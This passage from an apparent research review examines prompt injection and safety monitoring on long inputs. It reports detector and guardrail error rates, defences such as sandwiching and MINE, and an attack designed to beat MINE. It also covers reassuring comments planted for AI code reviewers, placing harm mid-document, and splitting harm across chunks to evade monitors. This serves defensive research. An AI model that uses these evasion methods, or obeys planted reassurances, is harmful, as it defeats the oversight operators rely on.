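Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers delivered the documents. For GPT models, they put the task in the system prompt and the document in the user's message, where models normally receive instructions. An agent would normally receive a document as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions there less weight. The attacker's goal matters too, because a high rating is a legitimate answer to the user's question and the model can give one without visibly abandoning its task.

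### Detectors that flag everything or nothing

Liu and colleagues also tested nine detectors, which only have to decide whether a document contains an injection. The ranges cover the four synthetic tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT; known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa; embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
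| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Four of the nine detectors were useless because they gave the same answer for every document. Results on the real documents were similar. PIShield came closest to being usable. It raised no false alarms and missed 13% of attacks in code review, but it missed 85% in email.

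A detector can fail this way even if it still distinguishes attacks from harmless text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the DeFuse detector on emails cut to seven lengths between 20 and 2,000 words, with 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each length. DeFuse scores short overlapping windows of text and uses the highest window score as the document's score. At 2,000 words, with the usual threshold, it flagged every harmless document. But in random pairs of one injected and one harmless document, the injected one still scored higher 99.8% of the time.

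A longer document gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the detector will flag a harmless document with two windows about 2% of the time and one with 400 windows about 98% of the time. Raising the threshold for longer documents would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch every attack at 2,000 words would still flag 30% of harmless documents.

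Some of the detectors in LongPIBench may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues report error rates at fixed thresholds, so their results don't show whether a detector fails because its threshold is badly set or because it can't recognise attacks. They also tried splitting documents into segments and flagging any document with a suspicious segment. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, as the calculation predicts.

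### The same questions at two lengths

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) published a cleaner comparison in *MINE* in November. They started with short passages, each paired with a question it answers. GPT-5.4-mini identified the sentence containing the answer, then expanded the text on either side without giving the answer away. This produced 694 pairs of short and long cases. The long versions, called LC-Inj-SQuAD, average 4,032 words, while short contexts in earlier work typically had 100 to 300. The question, the answer and the five types of attack are the same at both lengths.

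The researchers tested eight defences on three open models. A reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and a warning tells it that the data may be malicious. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted text, and a sandwich repeats the question after it. RAGDefender removes passages that look suspicious compared with the others. MELON reruns the model without the user's task and flags an attack if the model behaves the same way. INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that removes injections, and MINE, the researchers' own method, keeps only the passages most relevant to the question. The table shows the average attack success rate on short inputs, then on long ones.

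| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Spotlighting | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Sandwich | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MELON | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
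| INDIRECT-PIA | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

The large increases for the reminder and the warning, which Phan and colleagues attribute to dilution, appear only in Llama-3.1-70B. On the two other models, the reminder barely worked even on short inputs, so longer inputs could not weaken it much. With Qwen3-30B, the warning worked slightly better on long inputs than on short ones.

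The sandwich defense improved on all three models. It puts the user's question after the document, so the distance between the question and the answer stays the same however long the document is.

A low attack success rate doesn't mean that a defence is usable. With MELON, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 23% of the long questions correctly, compared with 30% with no defence. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but when the injection was disguised as a natural turn in a conversation, accuracy on the long versions fell to 20–26%, compared with 82–87% with MINE.

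The results also changed when Phan and colleagues designed an attack specifically to get past MINE. It plants two passages that match the document's topic, one near each end. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack's success rate rose with length from 5% to 23% against MINE and from 16% to 40% against the sandwich. MINE may have weakened because it keeps 40 passages from a long document but only five from a short one, which makes it easier for a planted passage to be kept.

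### Malicious code in large files

The long inputs in LC-Inj-SQuAD average about 5,000 tokens, and those in LongPIBench reach tens of thousands at most. Cloudflare (2026), which runs customers' code on its network, tested much larger inputs in a study published in April. Its staff had found a script containing thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. They took 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, added between 1 and 1,000 such comments, and asked seven models for a verdict, in 18,400 requests.

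On average, the models detected 67% of the scripts when no comments were added. Detection fell to 53% when comments made up less than 1% of a file. It rose to at least 98% when they made up more than a quarter, because so much reassurance was itself suspicious. Cloudflare concludes that sparse comments are the most deceptive.

File size is a simpler explanation for most of that drop, and the data support it. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, so the group below 1% contains mainly large files, which the models already handled poorly. Comparing models by the number of comments avoids this problem. On average across the seven models, 20 comments lowered detection by only about one percentage point. Detection fell from 90% to 67% for one cheaper model, but did not fall for any of the three leading models.

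File size made a much larger difference.

| File size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 99% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 12% |

The low figure for the largest files mixes two kinds of failure. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so Cloudflare had to shorten every file over 3 MB. In some cases, the malicious part may have been missing from what the model received. In others, the model received it but overlooked it among legitimate library code. Only the second is a failure of attention, and the study doesn't report how often each happened. Both help the attacker, and padding a script with a public library takes almost no effort.

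The large scripts may also have differed from the small ones in the kind of abuse they contained. Because every script was malicious, the study could not measure how often the models would flag harmless code. The 98% detection rate for files full of comments would be much less impressive if the models also flagged harmless files full of comments.

With 1,000 comments or more, two of the leading models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left these responses out of its detection rates, but they could matter a great deal in a real system, because software that blocks a script only after a clear verdict would let the script through. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the check, which removes this kind of injection from files of any size.

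### Length or task?

MetaSecAlign 8B fell from near-perfect protection to none, but the headline comparison alone can't establish that length was the cause. The older benchmarks also use different tasks, such as calling software tools, and their attackers mostly want something unrelated to the user's request.

Liu and colleagues ran another test that largely separates the two causes. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and varied how much of the paper they supplied. The attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 8B 0% of the time with only the abstract, 2% with the abstract and two other sections, and 78% with the whole paper. The 78% figure seems to be a mistake, since every figure in the row for full papers matches the average over all four tasks. Their separate result for full paper review is 100%, which makes the effect of length even larger.

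This defence held when the input was short, so the task alone did not defeat it. For paper review, it starts to fail somewhere between three sections and a full paper, which can exceed 10,000 tokens. With only the abstract, the attack already succeeded 92% of the time against the undefended model, so the extra text had little room to strengthen the attack and mostly weakened the defence.

The effect of length varies, however. Longer inputs made the reminder much less effective on one of three models and made the sandwich slightly more effective on all of them. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested an attack with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler and found that average success peaked at 8,000, though results differed between environments and attackers' goals. A forecaster can't assume that doubling the input will weaken a defence, and needs a separate curve of effectiveness against length for each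 combination of defence, model and task.

A clean test would use the same user task, attacker's goal, injection wording and defence settings at every document length. It would deliver the document the way a real product does, and lengthen it only with ordinary text from real documents. An injection halfway through a document gets further from both ends as the document grows, so position can't stay completely fixed and the test would have to vary it separately. The test would also need runs without an attack at every length, to check that the model can still do the task, and results for detectors at more than one threshold.

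Such a test would be expensive for the models that matter most. Injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 11,000 attempts at each length. At $18 per full input, testing the longest length alone would cost about $200,000, although caching could reduce this if researchers reused the same documents.

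## Monitor coverage: missed harm and false alarms

Several of the injection detectors that Liu and colleagues tested each flagged either all the long documents or none of them. Other monitors are prone to the same two failures. A monitor usually scores a long input in pieces, such as tokens or chunks of text, and then combines the scores into one verdict. How it combines them largely determines whether missed harm or false alarms increase with length.

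### Averaging or taking the maximum

Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens a score of about 0 and harmful tokens a score of about 10, and flags any input whose average is above 0.5. A 100-token harmful passage raises the average of a 1,000-token input to 1, so the probe flags it. The same passage raises the average of a million-token input to only 0.001. The probe misses the passage in any input longer than 2,000 tokens.

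Lowering the threshold for long inputs has limited benefit. If scores vary independently from token to token, the random variation in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the input's length, while the passage's contribution is inversely proportional to the length itself. Making the input 1,000 times as long therefore reduces the passage's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 32.

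A monitor can instead use the highest score of any piece. Harmless text then can't dilute the harmful passage's score, but each extra harmless piece is another chance for a false alarm.

The choice matters little on short texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) in answers to questions. Taking the maximum was better for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it improved the detectors' ranking score by only about two points out of 100 on average. A developer who relied on a test like this would not learn how much the two methods differ on long inputs.

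### False alarms over a whole session

False alarms accumulate over a session, as exposure to injections does. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability *f*, independently of the others, it flags a harmless session of *n* chunks at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. A million-token session contains 1,000 chunks of 1,000 tokens, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk flags 63% of harmless sessions of that length.

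The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more harm. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful chunks follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are four standard deviations apart. For a single chunk, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average gives a 1% false alarm rate and catches 95% of harmful chunks. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions with 1,000 chunks, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 100,000. This requires a threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the harmless average, which is also above the harmful average, so the monitor catches only 40% of harmful chunks.

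The table extends this to other lengths. Each harmful session contains exactly one harmful chunk. The last two columns use a threshold at which the monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions.

| Chunks in the session | Harmless sessions flagged at 0.1% per chunk | Recall, taking the maximum | Recall, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 61% | 3% |
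| 1,000 | 63% | 40% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 23% | 1.1% |

At 1,000 chunks, averaging the scores is barely better than flagging 1% of sessions at random. Taking the maximum score works much better, and a more accurate monitor could restore recall to 95%. That would require a gap of about 5.9 standard deviations between harmful and harmless scores, instead of four.

Real chunks are not independent. A security engineer's session may contain hundreds of chunks that resemble an attack, while a novelist's may contain none. This clustering reduces the number of harmless sessions that a monitor flags, but the monitor flags the same users repeatedly. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. At one false alarm per 100,000 chunks, an operator would need about a million harmless chunks, or a billion tokens, to see ten false alarms.

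### Guardrails on long text

The errors of a guardrail that reads a whole input at once look much like those of a monitor that averages its scores, although the guardrail does no literal averaging. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails in August, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They placed each harmful or harmless sample, drawn from 17 safety benchmarks, in Wikipedia text at five positions and with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs were roughly 44,000 tokens, about 4% of a million-token window.

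Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The share of harmless inputs that the guardrails correctly passed fell by only about one percentage point. The table shows some of the results, with the break point for a 70% recall minimum.

| Guardrail | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Falls below 70% between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
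| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 16,384 and 32,768 words |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 16,384 and 32,768 words |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 4,096 and 16,384 words |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 70% | 32% | 4,096 and 16,384 words |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 1,024 and 4,096 words |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | already below at 256 words |

None of the 15 met this standard at 32,768 words, and six failed even at 256. Results on short text poorly predicted results on long text. For example, WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were within three points of each other at 256 words but 69 points apart at 32,768.

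WildGuard's collapse was partly due to unreadable outputs, which made up about 40% of its outputs at the longest length and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, so an unreadable verdict was a miss if the input was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. In a real system, the effect would depend on how the software handles unclear verdicts, as with the garbled ones in Cloudflare's tests.

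**Dilution or length.** To separate the effects of dilution and length, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful sample until it filled the whole input, which made inputs that were just as long but contained no harmless text. Recall fell by 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points when Wikipedia text surrounded the sample, and they conclude that dilution is the main cause. This is good evidence that dilution matters a lot, but the test probably understates the effect of length. A guardrail that effectively ignores half of a long input will still detect harm if the whole input is harmful, but it could easily miss a single harmful passage.

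They also examined the internals of six of the guardrails. When the model gave its verdict, its attention on the harmful passage was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest, and its preference for "unsafe" over "safe" was weaker. Neither happened when the harmful sample filled the input. Across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, attention, preference and recall were positively correlated even after correcting for length. This is consistent with lost attention causing the misses but does not prove it.

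Two interventions test the cause more directly. When Chen and colleagues let the guardrails attend only to the harmful passage, recall on inputs of 8,192 words or more rose from 48% to 70%. When the guardrails could attend only to the same amount of random filler, recall fell to 24%, so shortening the input was not enough to improve it. The guardrails flagged some of these inputs without access to the harmful passage, which suggests that some of their correct flags on the full inputs were lucky. The researchers then multiplied the attention on the passage by up to eight in the 5% of attention heads (the parallel attention calculations in each layer) that tracked it best. This raised recall by at most 6.4 points, and the same change in random heads had no effect. Attention in these heads therefore explains some of the loss, but far from all of it.

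An attacker can also choose where to put the harmful passage. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points lower when the passage was in the middle than when it was at either end. Recall still fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversations, code or Chinese text instead of English Wikipedia.

General-purpose models show a similar decline at much shorter lengths. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small models could pick out the harmful sentences in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Recall fell as the lists grew. When the models judged each sentence separately, they missed few harmful ones but raised many false alarms. Llama-3 caught 98% of toxic comments this way, but 72% of the comments it flagged were harmless.

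### Checking text in chunks

One remedy for dilution is to split the input and check each part separately. Chen and colleagues used chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guardrail flagged any chunk. They measured performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Chunking raised the average F1 of six guardrails from 40 to between 76 and 78 out of 100 on 32,768-word inputs, but lowered it slightly on 256-word inputs.

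The false alarm rate grew with the number of chunks, as the formula predicts.

| Input length (words) | 64-word chunks: harmless inputs flagged | 512-word chunks: harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% (4 chunks) | 14% (1 chunk) |
| 4,096 | 44% (64 chunks) | 22% (8 chunks) |
| 32,768 | 75% (512 chunks) | 35% (64 chunks) |

The false-alarm rate grew more slowly than it would if chunks were independent, in which case a 22% rate with four chunks would imply almost 100% with 512. However, the researchers removed any Wikipedia passage that a guardrail in their screening set flagged as unsafe, so the rate might rise more steeply with ordinary text. The starting rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because some of the harmless samples came from benchmarks designed to look dangerous.

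The best version of the method chose the chunk size based on input length and kept any flag the guardrail had raised on the whole input. It improved the main score by an average of 22 points across five tests. Detection of many-shot jailbreaks rose from 74% to 100%, probably because each faked exchange is recognisably harmful on its own.

On the Wikipedia test, though, the false alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%. This looks worthwhile when measured by F1 because 58% of the test inputs were harmful. If only one input in 1,000 were harmful, a 29% false alarm rate would produce at least 290 wrong flags for every correct one. A monitor like this could help an operator decide which sessions to check again, but its flags alone would not justify blocking users.

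Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening the attention of the heads that track harmful text, without splitting the input. This improved the main score by 13 points and raised the false alarm rate only to 22%. It processed less than twice as many tokens as a single check, while chunking processed almost three times as many on long inputs. Both methods add to the processing already needed for a second model to read everything. Customers who rent a guardrail as a service can't use the attention method, because it requires access to the guardrail's internals.

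### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A probe avoids most of that computation because it reads activations that the monitored model has already produced. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

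Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested whether such probes still work on very long inputs. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set the thresholds on short inputs and, with one exception, trained the probes only on short inputs. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

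The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

- An averaging probe gives every token the same weight.
- An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight. The weights still add up to one, so a very large number of slightly relevant tokens can outweigh a few highly relevant ones.
- A moving-average probe, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed for long inputs, keeps a running score in which each new token counts for half. It uses the highest value the running score reaches.
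- A maximum-based probe has several heads, each of which scores tokens in its own way. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up.
- A rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, and text outside the window can't dilute the score.

The table includes two general-purpose models that read the same inputs as text.

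| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum-based probe, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
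| Maximum-based probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The results fit the arithmetic for both missed attacks and false alarms. The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, while the 20-head maximum-based probe caught all of them but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. On short inputs, the two probes had almost the same false alarm rate. A probe with 20 heads should cause more false alarms than one with 10, since each head adds another maximum. But the maximum-based probes also varied a lot between training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

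Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further tests. Its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%, far less than the formula would suggest for inputs of this length. This is probably because ordinary code scores well below the threshold almost everywhere, so extra code adds few chances for a false alarm. Harmless security work might be different. The probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and the researchers did not test such questions in long inputs.

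Several monitors missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. The long attacks came from a different set of requests, which may have been easier to recognise, so this does not show that length helped the monitors. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only about 231 long attacks. If that is right, the rolling-window probe missed just seven fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between either of them and the averaging probe is far too large to be chance.

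Some types of attack were a greater problem for the selected probe than length was. It missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as a story.

Only one attention probe was also trained on long inputs. It missed just 1.3% of long attacks, so the attention design can handle this length if trained on suitable examples. Training it took 22 times the resources of training on short inputs, mainly because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate despite being trained only on short inputs. A developer can therefore prepare a probe for longer inputs by changing how it combines scores, before having any long examples to train on.

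Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The system treats inputs with very low probe scores as harmless and those with very high scores as harmful, and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade made the fewest errors when Flash read about 8% of inputs. A cheaper setting made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

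Anthropic independently developed a similar design in the same month, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). A cascade can only be as good on long inputs as its low-compute first stage. If that stage were an averaging probe, it would probably give a long attack a clearly low score, and the cascade would not pass the attack to the stronger model.

### A probe trained on agent sessions

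Reflection AI, which develops the Beam language model, took the more expensive approach of training its probe on long sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) used about 52,000 sessions with a median length of 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score for a token can reflect earlier ones. On a server with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% when it had its own processor.

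The probe flags a session if any chunk crosses the threshold, so longer sessions still give it more chances for a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues accounted for the usual session length by setting thresholds on whole sessions, one that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions and a stricter one that flagged at most 1%. These thresholds may not suit sessions much longer than those in the validation set.

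Detection fell sharply at the stricter setting, as we would expect from the calculation with normal distributions. The probe caught 93% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting but only 65% at the 1% setting. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the same sessions as text, caught 73% at the 5% setting and 28% at the 1% setting.

At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught 93% of harmful sessions and the probe caught 94%. The probe's advantage was mainly in finding where the harm was. This becomes more useful as sessions grow, because a reviewer must search the whole session if a flag doesn't give a location. The probe learned to locate harm from training labels on chunks of each session. When the researchers labelled whole sessions instead, it became slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful requests in them. Its score for finding requests fell from about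 0.90 to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Alarms could also come late. In 28% of harmful test sessions, the first flag came after the first harmful chunk, and another 6% had no flag.

All the monitors got worse at detection as the amount of text before a chunk grew. The Iris probe had the best estimated score at every length. Alfano and colleagues caution that only 29 sessions had 128,000 tokens or more before the chunk, and that long sessions differed in content from short ones. The decline therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

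The results on false alarms are more reassuring. The researchers ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of them. It flagged about 19% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, though that sample was small. The false alarm rate can evidently depend as much on the kind of harmless work as on the amount. An operator whose customers write ordinary software could use a much lower threshold than one whose customers test networks for weaknesses.

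The probe also did well against recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. It reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without a flag from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Robustness to length differs between monitors

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite missed similar shares of short attacks, but Flash Lite missed nine times as many long ones. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard diverged in the same way. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) reports the same pattern on a very different task.

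The monitors had to decide whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. A single transcript may not show this, because a leaked address can look just like the right one. Xu therefore gave each monitor two runs of the same request, changing only the other customer's data between them, and the rule that if the answer also changed, there was a leak.

Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Two of the seven models lost up to 39 points of accuracy, and the other five stayed level or gained up to nine points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model followed this pattern. Nothing in the short-session results predicted which two would fail. Seven models, some of them from 2024, are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that an operator can't safely infer a monitor's break point from its short-session accuracy or from the average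 of other monitors.

Monitors given only one transcript performed no better than chance at any length. A longer context window would not help them, because the evidence is missing from the text.

### Harm spread across chunks

Chunking catches harm only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself. An attacker can evade it by dividing a harmful request into parts that each seem innocent. An agent can also do harm through a series of reasonable-looking steps, such as copying a file at one point and changing its permissions at another. Even a classifier that judged every chunk correctly in isolation would miss both kinds of harm.

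Anthropic's earlier classifiers had this weakness. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes "reconstruction attacks" that scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless text. Anthropic responded by replacing its separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also trained probes with a weighting that lets them treat a text's opening as harmless when only later text makes it harmful. Without this weighting, training would push probes to flag innocent openings, which would raise their false alarm rate.

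Checking every combination of chunks would work poorly, because a session with 1,000 chunks has 499,500 pairs. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions, a monitor could wrongly flag only about one pair in 50 million. If the scores for pairs were independent and as well separated as the chunk scores in the earlier calculation, recall would be about 7%, compared with 40% for single chunks. Harm spread over three or more chunks would be even harder to find.

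Xu proves a related result for monitors that compare two runs of a request. Suppose a response has many parts, and each differs between runs for harmless reasons with probability *q*. If a monitor flags any difference, its false alarm rate grows with the number of parts it checks, just as it does with the number of chunks. If a leak is equally likely to be in any part, the best number of parts to check is

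−1 / ln(1 − q)

This number does not depend on how many parts there are. When *q* is 5%, it is about 20, so in a response with 1,000 parts the monitor would leave 98% of them unchecked. In Xu's experiments, a narrow check wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean sessions but caught only 1.4% of the leaks outside the part it examined. A broad check caught 90% of those leaks but wrongly flagged 76% of clean sessions.

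A more promising approach is to track suspicious events and look for links between them. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an attacker spread a harmful change to a program over several updates. Adding a monitor that tracked links between the updates cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. Monitors that only received more of the raw history were still easy to evade.

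OpenAI also added monitoring of a long-running model's whole trajectory, meaning its full sequence of actions, before restoring limited internal access to the model in July, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Such a monitor has to fit the trajectory into its own effective length. Reading everything at once risks the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured, while reading a summary may lose the details that connect one step to another, much as compaction loses standing instructions.

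## The cost of auditing what a model has read

Someone still has to confirm a monitor's flags, and can find its misses only by checking the text it passed. An operator can do these checks before the model uses an input, which delays the work, or afterwards, which may be too late to prevent harm. Agents choose much of what they read as they work, so nobody can check all of it in advance.

### Human reading time

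*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person would need about 52 hours to read the 750,000 words in a million tokens. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so they would need 42 to 71 hours.

An audit will probably be slower, because the reviewer is looking for something an attacker may have tried to hide. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 200 words a minute for people reading to learn. At that rate, the reading would take more than 62 hours. Scanning for particular words is faster, but the reviewer has to know which words to look for.

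The number of words in a million tokens also varies. According to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so a million tokens may hold only about 577,000 words. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured 1.73 characters per token in agents' raw logs at the software company Salesforce, compared with about four in ordinary English. But much of a log is file paths, code and punctuation, which people read more slowly than 238 words a minute.

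The average reader would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read a run of 13 million tokens, and about 26 years of full-time work to read a billion. An audit after the fact can also have a deadline. Anthropic by default requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring of its Fable models. Someone reading eight hours a day would cover about 4.6 million tokens in that time. A team could divide the text, but then no one reader would see a connection between distant passages.

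### What spot checks can find

Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample. If they read a fraction *f* of the text, they find a single hidden passage with probability *f*. If there are *k* passages scattered independently, they find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful passage they read.

| Share read | Time per million tokens | Chance of finding a single passage | Chance of finding at least one of 10 | Chance of finding at least one of 100 |
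|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 minutes | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 2.6 hours | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 5.3 hours | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 26 hours | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks are good at finding a fault that an agent repeats, such as a rule it breaks on every tenth page. They are poor at finding a single planted instruction, because a reader must check 95% of the text to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They are worse still when the harm is visible only to someone who compares two passages, because a reader who samples 10% of the text has about a 1% chance of seeing both.

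Sampling can also make reviewers overconfident about very long runs. If they read 300 random passages of 1,000 tokens each and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such passages are faulty, however long the run is. But a billion-token run contains a million of these passages, so nearly 10,000 of them could still be faulty.

The sample has to be unpredictable, too. If reviewers always read the opening pages, an attacker will put the instruction later.

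### The price of a full reading by a model

Having a model read a million tokens costs between 30 cents and about $20. The table gives the input cost of one complete reading, based on Anthropic's *Pricing*, its product page for Fable 5.2, and the price lists of OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Split into short requests | In the longest requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | about $19 |
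| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The two columns differ where a developer charges more for long requests. Splitting the text into shorter requests avoids the surcharge and reduces dilution, but it separates passages that are harmful only together.

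All three companies halve their prices for batch processing, which returns results later. This suits an audit after the fact but not a check that an agent has to wait for. The reviewer's output costs extra. A 1,000-token verdict from Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents, but reasoning as long as the input would add $40 to the $8 input cost.

Even so, paying a person an assumed wage of $50 an hour for 52 hours of reading would cost $2,600, more than 300 times the price of Fable 5.2's input. But the cheapest models may not be adequate substitutes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed a lot on long inputs.

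### Rereading a growing session

A reviewer that reads the session only once, at the end, finds harm only after the agent has finished. A reviewer that checks during the session can catch harm sooner, but the compute it needs depends on how much text it rereads.

Suppose a session has *n* turns and each adds *t* tokens. A model that receives the whole history at every turn processes

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

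tokens in total. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this growth in experiments. They gave an agent a chain of files, each containing a number to add to a total and the name of the next file, and sent it the full history at every step. The average run cost $0.48 with 30 files, about $1.82 with 60 and $7.49 with 120. With 120 files, the history was about 33,000 tokens long by the end, but the agent had processed 2.37 million tokens.

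Caching lowers the price of rereading but not its rate of growth. If new text costs *p* per token and cached text costs *c*, the total is

p × t × n + c × t × n(n − 1)/2

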